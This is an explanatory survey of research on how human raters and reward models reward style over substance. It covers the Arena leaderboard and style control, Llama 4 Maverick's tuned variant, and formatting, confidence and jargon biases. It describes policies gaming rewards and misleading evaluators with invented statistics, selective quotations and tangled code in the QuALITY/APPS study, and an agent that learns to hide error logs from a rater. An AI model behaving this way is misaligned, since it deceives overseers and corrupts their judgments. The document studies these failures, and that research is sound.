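Controlling for layout alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, although length has the largest coefficient. Length and layout are correlated, since long replies tend to contain more lists and headings. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because it then included some of the effect of length.

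In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the features, using a language model to classify the tone of each reply. Length remained by far the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238. Emojis had almost no effect once the other features were in the formula. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time.

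Style control was still in use in 2026. LMArena's open-source ranking software implements it as an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. In April 2026, Arena published the history of its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the control. In August 2025, LMArena had announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) that the search ranking would use the ordinary formula by default, because style affected votes on search replies differently and the team had not yet studied how.

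### When the extra length is the substance

LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality can rise together, for example when a reply to a reasoning question includes a worked explanation. The regression estimates an average strength for each model but doesn't measure the quality of individual replies. When voters prefer a reply for its explanation, the regression can therefore attribute their preference to its length.

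In an extreme hypothetical case, voters care only about how many useful steps a reply contains, every useful step takes 100 tokens, and no reply contains padding. Length then predicts the votes as well as the number of steps does. Style control could therefore attribute a thorough model's whole advantage to length and rank it level with a terse one, even though voters preferred the thorough model for its useful steps.

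The tone results may be a case of this. LMArena's example of a very negative reply answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says this never happened and calls the question nonsense. If replies with this tone often correct a false premise, voters may have preferred them for being right.

The data company Scale AI found a similar pattern among different users on its own platform. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), replies 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of comparisons, and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. The researchers suspect that people associate the wait with more careful thinking.

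Scale AI compared versions of Claude that reason at length before replying with versions that don't. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, but they were also slower. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. This corrects the ranking if users were rewarding the wait itself, but it penalises better answers if the wait came with better reasoning, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

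LMSYS proposed randomised trials, because changing only the length or layout of a reply would directly show the effect of that change. In July 2026, Arena took another approach and began measuring factual errors. For a sample of about 130,000 text comparisons, it extracted the factual claims in each reply and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. The reply with the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality. Arena then fits one set of model strengths to both the human votes and the factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality.

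About 87% of the claims were true. Models that did well in votes were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Anthropic's models generally did better in the votes and OpenAI's newest models on accuracy. The comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two replies. It does suggest that developers who select models by votes can't count on accuracy improving too.

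The factuality score has its own bias, which favors replies that claim little. It averages over claims, so a reply with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than a reply with a single true claim. A reply with no checkable claims scores the same as a truthful one and higher than one whose claims are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking pedantic and says that the easiest way to avoid errors is to claim nothing. A model trained only on this score could exploit it by saying very little, and the votes are meant to counteract that.

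### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it ranked second on Chatbot Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison at first assumed that this was the model Meta had released. He later updated the post to point out that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

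Chatbot Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's replies were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When the ranking controlled for style, the model fell from second place to fifth. Meta's publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

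The site's operators wrote, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the site and announced changes to their rules. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer seeking an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes a model from the ranking if the two turn out to differ. Developers may still test several unreleased variants privately before choosing one.

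The ranks exaggerate the difference between the two versions, since The Decoder notes that many models on the list had nearly the same score. Even so, the experimental version dropped only three places under style control, and the public version ranked 27 places below that. Length and layout, as the site measured them, therefore seem to explain only part of the gap. Tone may explain some of the rest, because the experimental version also dropped when LMArena controlled for tone and emojis. The experimental version may also have given better answers to the kind of question that people ask on the site. The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but no one published a check of how often each version was correct, so it is unclear how much the tuning reduced accuracy.

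The leaderboard was gamed in a simpler sense, because readers would have wrongly assumed that the second-place ranking applied to the model available for download. Whether the chattier style was itself a fault depends on whether users were right to value it. That question arose more sharply in a later episode with GPT-4o.

### A few hundred pairs with the same content

Chatbot Arena votes compare replies that differ in many ways at once. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of format by removing only one feature, such as bold text or a list, from replies that contained it. The two versions had the same content, so they were equally correct. A judge indifferent to format should favour the formatted version half the time.

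Few of the automated judges tested came close to an even split. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 76%. One reward model, FsfairX, chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%. The evidence on human raters was only observational. In nearly 50,000 arena votes, 7.6% of winning replies contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of losing ones, and 39% of winners contained lists, compared with 32% of losers. These figures face the same objection as style control, because the better-organised replies may also have had better content.

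The researchers then tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started from UltraFeedback, a set of replies that GPT-4 had rated, and removed every example that contained the feature being tested. They added a few of their matched pairs to the remaining data, always labelling the formatted version as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favoured the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

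| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs at most. So few are enough because the two versions in each pair have the same content, and the reward model can fit the labels only by scoring the format. The rest of the data doesn't counteract this, because the researchers had removed every example from which the reward model could have learned that lists and bold text don't matter. Ordinary data would contain examples on both sides, so a few hundred biased pairs might have less effect. The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the biased training pairs, which makes the bias easier to detect.

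Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train a small Llama 3 model, the policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote five replies, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair for DPO. The policy already used lists and bold text often, and the biased reward models made it use them more. The researchers point out that a policy can change its format more easily than it can improve its content. When five replies are about equally good, adding a list may be the only change that reliably raises the score.

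### Testing reward models on preference and on correctness

If a reward model can agree with voters and still do badly on correctness, developers need to test the two separately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part uses 16,038 arena votes from 6,120 people to measure how often a reward model agrees with voters. The other contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Each prompt has 32 replies, which a program has marked as correct or incorrect.

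In one of the correctness tests, the reward model scores a right reply and a wrong reply to the same prompt. Random choice would favour the right reply in 50% of pairs. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, favoured it in 69% on average, with 79% in mathematics but only 59% on graduate-level science questions. Several well-known reward models did no better than chance on programming, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 49%.

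Length is also an unreliable cue to correctness. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer replies, scored 50% in mathematics, no better than chance. In programming it scored 31%, which means that the longer program was usually the wrong one. A reward model that had learned from voters to favour length would tend to choose the wrong program on these tasks.

Frick and colleagues also simulated what happens when a developer generates several replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Generating more replies raises the chance of getting a correct one, but also the chance of getting a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On the programming test, many reward models eventually picked worse replies as the number to choose from grew towards 32.

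To find out which of their measures matter for training, the researchers trained language models with different reward models and then entered the trained models in the arena, so they judged success by human preference. A reward model that had learned to favor long replies, as voters do, could do well by this standard without improving accuracy, so the separate correctness scores are useful.

Those scores can't show that a reward model is unaffected by method and style. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, a reward model could score 100% on the correctness test, as long as no wrong reply had 2.5 units more style than the right one it was paired with. It would still give different scores to two correct replies that differed in style. The benchmark doesn't test for this, because Frick and colleagues discard every prompt for which all 32 replies are right or all are wrong, reasoning that no reply is then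 better than another.

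## Confident wording: what raters miss and what reward models add

Arena's votes record which reply people chose, but not whether they noticed its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group to rate replies overall and another to identify specific errors, then varied how confident the replies sounded. The language models they used are long out of date, but few experiments separate so clearly what raters care about from what they overlook.

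### Overall ratings and specific errors

Four language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Reference texts from the source collections brought the total to 900. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or getting a fact wrong, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

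The researchers then modelled the overall rating as a weighted sum of the errors, so that each weight estimated how much an error lowered the rating. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the user's request) had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error had no weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, too few to tell whether raters care about them.

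People can spot a refusal at a glance, but they may need to do a search to find a false statement. Agreement between error-checkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters and error-checkers also worked quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for rating two texts and 60 pence for checking two texts for errors, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, people typically spent less than a minute and a half rating two texts and less than three minutes checking two for errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features.

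The error-checkers also gave overall ratings, and these tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the first group's ratings did, so looking for errors first changed what the ratings rewarded. But the error-checkers didn't judge each error independently. When the researchers showed them a text written for a different request, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, and they also marked more factual errors in it. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then let it influence how they judge the details.

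### Factual errors in an assertive reply

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and others to use simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 replies, and separate groups again gave overall ratings and marked errors. The instructions might have changed how many errors the replies actually contained, so the researchers checked 300 of them themselves. They left refusals out of the main analysis because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

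| Instruction | Replies in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Replies in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in cautious replies at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive replies at only about a tenth of it. The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers thought the cautious replies were the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Inconsistency followed a similar pattern. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

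The researchers' own rates are less certain. If they spread their 300 checks evenly over the five styles, each rate rests on about 60 replies, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to about seven replies. They acknowledge that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. The main finding, that crowdworkers missed most errors and missed more of them in assertive replies, depends less on that gap.

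The finding doesn't depend on raters liking confidence, because even a rater who cares only about correctness (b = 0 in the formula for Arena votes) can respond only to the errors they notice. With the crowdworkers' figures, assertive replies seem correct 97.8% of the time and cautious ones 92.9%, so the assertive style gains 0.049 × a on average. With the researchers' figures, it should lose 0.121 × a. The crowdworkers' labels would favour an assertive tone because it hides mistakes, much as the camera angle hid failures in OpenAI's grasping task.

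### Before and after training

Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise quality scores, but good replies could also simply sound more assured. They also compared Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, to Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores by a different method. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. This suggests that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

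Later studies compared related models before and after RLHF. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that GPT and Llama 2 base models used more hedges, such as "I think", than expressions of certainty, and that their RLHF versions did the opposite. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Before RLHF the models used much of the scale, but afterwards they mostly gave high scores. When the researchers trained models themselves, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but made stated confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

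### A mild dislike of hedging and a severe penalty

The overconfidence could come from the raters or from the reward model that stands in for them. *Relying on the Unreliable* examines both, and finds that raters mildly disliked hedging but did not prefer emphatic certainty. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the replies raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), contrary to what the researchers expected. Hedges were also more common in rejected replies (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text.

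A reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on these datasets, reacted far more strongly. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers gave the reward model only openings with no answers, and these hardly resemble ordinary replies.

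Leng and colleagues took two copies of the same complete reply and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the reply. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so raters had probably never judged them. The models' preference for high scores must have carried over from something else, perhaps confident wording.

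### What raters reward in seven datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for raters' preferences without deciding in advance which features to test. For each pair of replies, they turned the difference between the two texts into a list of numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference with about 4 of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much that feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, with length held equal.

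In most datasets, raters preferred direct, relevant replies and structured layouts. Headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's win rate on Arena by 19 percentage points. Raters' reactions to confidence varied more:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
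| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |

On contested topics, raters penalised both too much certainty and too little engagement, which is evidence against the idea that people simply reward confidence. But the figures are correlations, and a reply that "deflects" may both sound unsure and fail to answer the question. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results don't show how raters weigh confidence against correctness.

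### Reward models that favour what people dislike

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models judge the same pairs of replies to see how their preferences differed. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 replies to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to reduce it again. Each pair consisted of these two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting wouldn't favour either one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions needed expertise in language technology.

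On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human judgements, since the judges often disagreed with each other.

The source of the bias depended on the feature. The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, so this preference came from people. But the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

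The training data offer an explanation for why a reward model trained on people's choices could favour something people dislike. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply contained jargon, raters chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features such as jargon occur together with other qualities in ordinary replies, while the rewritten pairs hold those qualities constant.

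Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that raters value substance and mildly dislike jargon, so that when only one reply contains jargon,

P(jargon reply preferred) = logistic(2 × difference in substance − 0.3).

Suppose also that knowledgeable writers use more jargon, so the reply with jargon has one unit more substance than the other reply in 60% of pairs and one unit less in the remaining 40%. Raters then prefer the reply with jargon in 85% of the first group and 9% of the second, or about 54% of all pairs. A reward model that can't detect substance will fit these labels best by giving jargon a weight of +0.18, although the raters' own weight is −0.3. A reward model that detected substance perfectly would learn −0.3, and real ones presumably learn a weight somewhere in between.

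Suppose two replies have the same substance and only one contains jargon. The raters choose the jargon version 43% of the time. The reward model always scores it higher, because even a small positive weight on jargon raises its score. During training, a policy can therefore increase its reward by adding jargon without adding substance.

Movva and colleagues also found that, in the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Raters seemed to mark these replies down because sustainability had little to do with what users had asked, not because they were hostile to the environment. A reward model might learn to penalise the subject itself, even in answers to questions where it matters.

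When a reward model disagrees with its raters, the error may be in the human label. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an OpenAssistant reward model that, even after training on HH-RLHF, gave the rejected reply the higher score in 26% of that dataset's pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged the replies, agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as the raters did both before and after this training, but in only 34% of those it had ranked the opposite way both times. Some of the labels in the second group may be careless or ambiguous, though the two models could also share a bias.

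### Adding contrast examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They started with labelled pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected reply and kept the chosen reply as the winner. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

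Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. It fell by 3.4 points for length, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, but these changes were also within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the rises to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

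The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the unwanted feature appears only in losing replies. A reward model can fit the labels by penalising that feature everywhere, even when a list or a technical term would help the reader. Leng and colleagues avoided this problem when correcting overconfidence. They rewarded high stated confidence on chosen replies and low stated confidence on rejected ones, so neither was always rewarded. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, their method reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

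### What a linear correction removes

Retraining isn't the only option. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected the internal calculations of five finished reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. A reward model represents a text as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. To find the direction associated with hedging, the researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference. They scaled this to length 1 to get a direction p, and then removed it from every text:

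corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p.

Here p · h measures how strongly the text shows the feature, and α sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum w · h, then

corrected score = w · h − α × (p · h) × (w · p).

The last term is the amount the feature added to the score. For example, if hedging has w · p = −0.8 and a hedged answer has p · h = 1.5, the correction adds 1.2 points back to the answer's score.

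This worked for three biases:

- **Uncertainty.** Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards they penalised hedging less. They still preferred direct answers to questions on which they could pick out the right answer, but preferred hedged answers on the others.
- **Length.** The older OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction reduced both biases. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for length had gone too far in the newer models.
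- **Position.** All five reward models favoured answers in certain places in a list of options, and the correction reduced this in three of them.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed little, from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the reward models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this but made the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. Agreement is sometimes the correct response, so a correction that treats all agreement alike removes useful information too.

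The other bias that was hard to correct was a preference for, or against, text that resembles a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each reply was to one model compared with a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and reward was only about 0.1 on average, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. The researchers argue that this kind of style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture it.

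Successfully correcting one bias can push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training. Replies became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can give identical results whether a correction has worked, gone too far or shifted the policy towards another bias. Such tests don't include the new replies that a policy learns to write once training rewards them.

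## The QuALITY experiment: a judge who cannot see the evidence

The crowdworkers who missed factual errors in assertive replies could look facts up, but a judge without access to the facts has to go by the argument alone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models to answer reading questions and write programs, and found that people approved far more of the models' wrong answers after this training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Other researchers later discovered that the reward model for the reading questions had never received the passages, and that the policy had received only the opening lines of each passage.

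### Reading questions and programs

QuALITY is a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose an option and argued for it. For APPS, a set of programming problems, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote Python programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

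The researchers used three rewards:

- The task reward came from a reward model trained on about 8,500 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.
- The Arena reward, also for QuALITY, came from a reward model trained on about 38,700 Chatbot Arena votes.
- The two-test reward, for APPS, was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The two-test reward is a verifiable reward, but its purpose was to imitate hurried raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

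People judged the model's answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests.

| | QuALITY, task reward | QuALITY, Arena reward | APPS, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, all answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
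| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the Arena reward, it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options. On APPS, it started at about 35%.

The abstract reports that the rate of false approvals rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, with the task reward, and by 18.3% on APPS, with the two-test reward. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it missed.

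The evaluators didn't become careless. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the policy was trained.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contained obvious flaws, such as defending option A and then concluding B. The trained policy argued more consistently and supported its answers with selective quotations or invented evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

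The policy gave its answer before writing the argument, so the argument can't have produced the answer. A more persuasive argument was therefore no more faithful to how the policy reached its answer.

The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organised and the evaluator easily found the mistake.

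Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the policy trained with the two-test reward, the detector did little better than chance.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less. On QuALITY, the arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, presumably because the reward depended only on the chosen option. On APPS, the correctness reward differed from the two-test reward only in requiring a program to pass all the tests. A model can therefore game a verifiable reward that checks too little in much the same way as it games a rater.

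### What the reward model and the policy received

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted in December 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, began as an attempt to build on this experiment. When they reran it, the trained policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter. Even before this training, the published model had chosen B in 88.5% of cases. They looked for an explanation in the code and found two problems with the QuALITY experiments.

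The reward model received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The people whose judgements went into the task reward also lacked the full passage, but Chandna and colleagues point out that these judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two sides.

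The other problem was that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. A policy that guessed on these and got all the others right would reach an accuracy of about 57%. Accuracy could therefore improve little under any reward, and the policy could gain more reward by arguing better than by answering more accurately. Accuracy did rise when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, so if that run used the same shortened passages, the policy could still learn something from them.

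The APPS code had a milder version of this problem. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS result.

### The replication

Chandna and colleagues first reran the Arena-reward experiment as it stood and got the same pattern, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

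- The reward model and the policy both received the whole passage.
- Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2, which can't process more than 4,096 tokens at once.
- The policy reasoned before it answered, and the reward model had new instructions, which told it to judge whether the answer was correct and which quotations matched the passage.

The gaming disappeared, and accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% before training to 72% after. In the training log, accuracy starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.

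To isolate the effect of the passages, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the gaming had disappeared even without the passages. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and the researchers didn't test which.

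Their definition of gaming requires accuracy to fall, but a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is also raising the reward without doing the task. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the policy was learning to make empty arguments sound better.

The replication covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget, and each long-passage run took eight high-end processors about three days. They didn't retrain with the task reward or on APPS. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether people would approve fewer of the new policy's wrong answers.

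### The original team's reply

In a reply included in the critique, Wen and colleagues say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate flawed supervision. They say they withheld the passage because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long text, and because earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges with less information than the model. They never instructed or trained the policy to deceive, and they consider it unintended that the policy misled people, because the reward models' flaws differ considerably from those of real evaluators. They defend the shortened passages on the grounds that common training software also truncates text and many companies can't afford long inputs. They accept that people may disagree about where intentional design begins, but stand by their conclusion.

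The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme but recognisable stand-in for a rater who doesn't open it. But withholding the passage from the policy doesn't represent any weakness in raters, and it removes most of the policy's chance to earn reward by being right, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid.

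The human results don't depend on that dispute. People who had the passage and three minutes approved wrong answers more often when they came from the trained policy. How often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy remains uncertain.

### What access to the passage changes

A judge who can't see the passage is easy to exploit. If arguments with quotations tend to be right in the labelled data, a reward model that can't check quotations will give those arguments higher scores, much as one that can't detect substance may give jargon higher scores. A policy can then raise its reward by inventing a quotation for every answer.

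A judge who cannot see the evidence can reward only how an argument sounds. That may still help the judge choose correctly, because an argument that contradicts itself is probably worse than one that doesn't, and some options are implausible even without the evidence. But if both arguments are coherent and both options are plausible, the judge has no way to tell which is right.

A judge who has the passage can reward correct answers, but may not. The readers in the human study had the passage and still approved 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the Arena reward. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

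The replication doesn't settle how much the judge's access matters, because Chandna and colleagues always gave the passage to the reward model and the policy together. These are the accuracies they measured with the newer model:

| | Reward model has the passage | Reward model lacks the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy has the passage | 72% | Not tested |
| Policy has only the opening | Not tested | Close to chance |

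The result fits the view that raters reward what they can verify, but it doesn't prove it. If a policy with the whole passage and a reward model without it also reached 72%, the improvement would have come from what the policy could read, whereas accuracy near 50% would mean the improvement depended on what the judge could check.

### Raters who know they are missing something

The idea of a judge with partial information also has a mathematical theory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume a rater who cares about what really happened, sees only part of it and knows this. The rater considers everything that could have produced the visible part and averages over the possibilities:

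apparent value = average true value of what the rater thinks may have happened

The rater's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values as the scores. With enough of these labels, a reward model learns the apparent value, and training then favours whichever policy has the highest apparent value on average. For any policy,

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

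Suppose that training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Lang and colleagues prove that the rater must then overestimate this policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. They call it deceptive inflation when a policy gains by increasing the rater's overestimate, and overjustification when it sacrifices true value to reduce the underestimate. Neither term implies that the policy intends anything.

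Both of their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads only a log. In the example of deceptive inflation, the agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to add a package called CUDA, which works half the time. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure then loses 6 because the rater dislikes hidden failures. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, and a rater who sees that log considers the two equally likely.

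If the agent logs errors, its total is 11 or −4, an average of 3.5, which the rater estimates correctly. If it hides them, its true total is 11 or −5, an average of 3.0. But the rater values the ambiguous log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, so the average appears to be (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, it would stop only if the rater became more than 83% sure that such a log hid a failure.

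In the example of overjustification, the agent has installed Python, worth 1 point, and can try to add the NumPy package, which also works half the time. Success is worth 5 points and a visible failure loses 1. By default a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can produce a long log that proves success, but this lowers the score by 1 point because the rater would rather not read it. This rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, so a silent log looks worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

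| What the agent does | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
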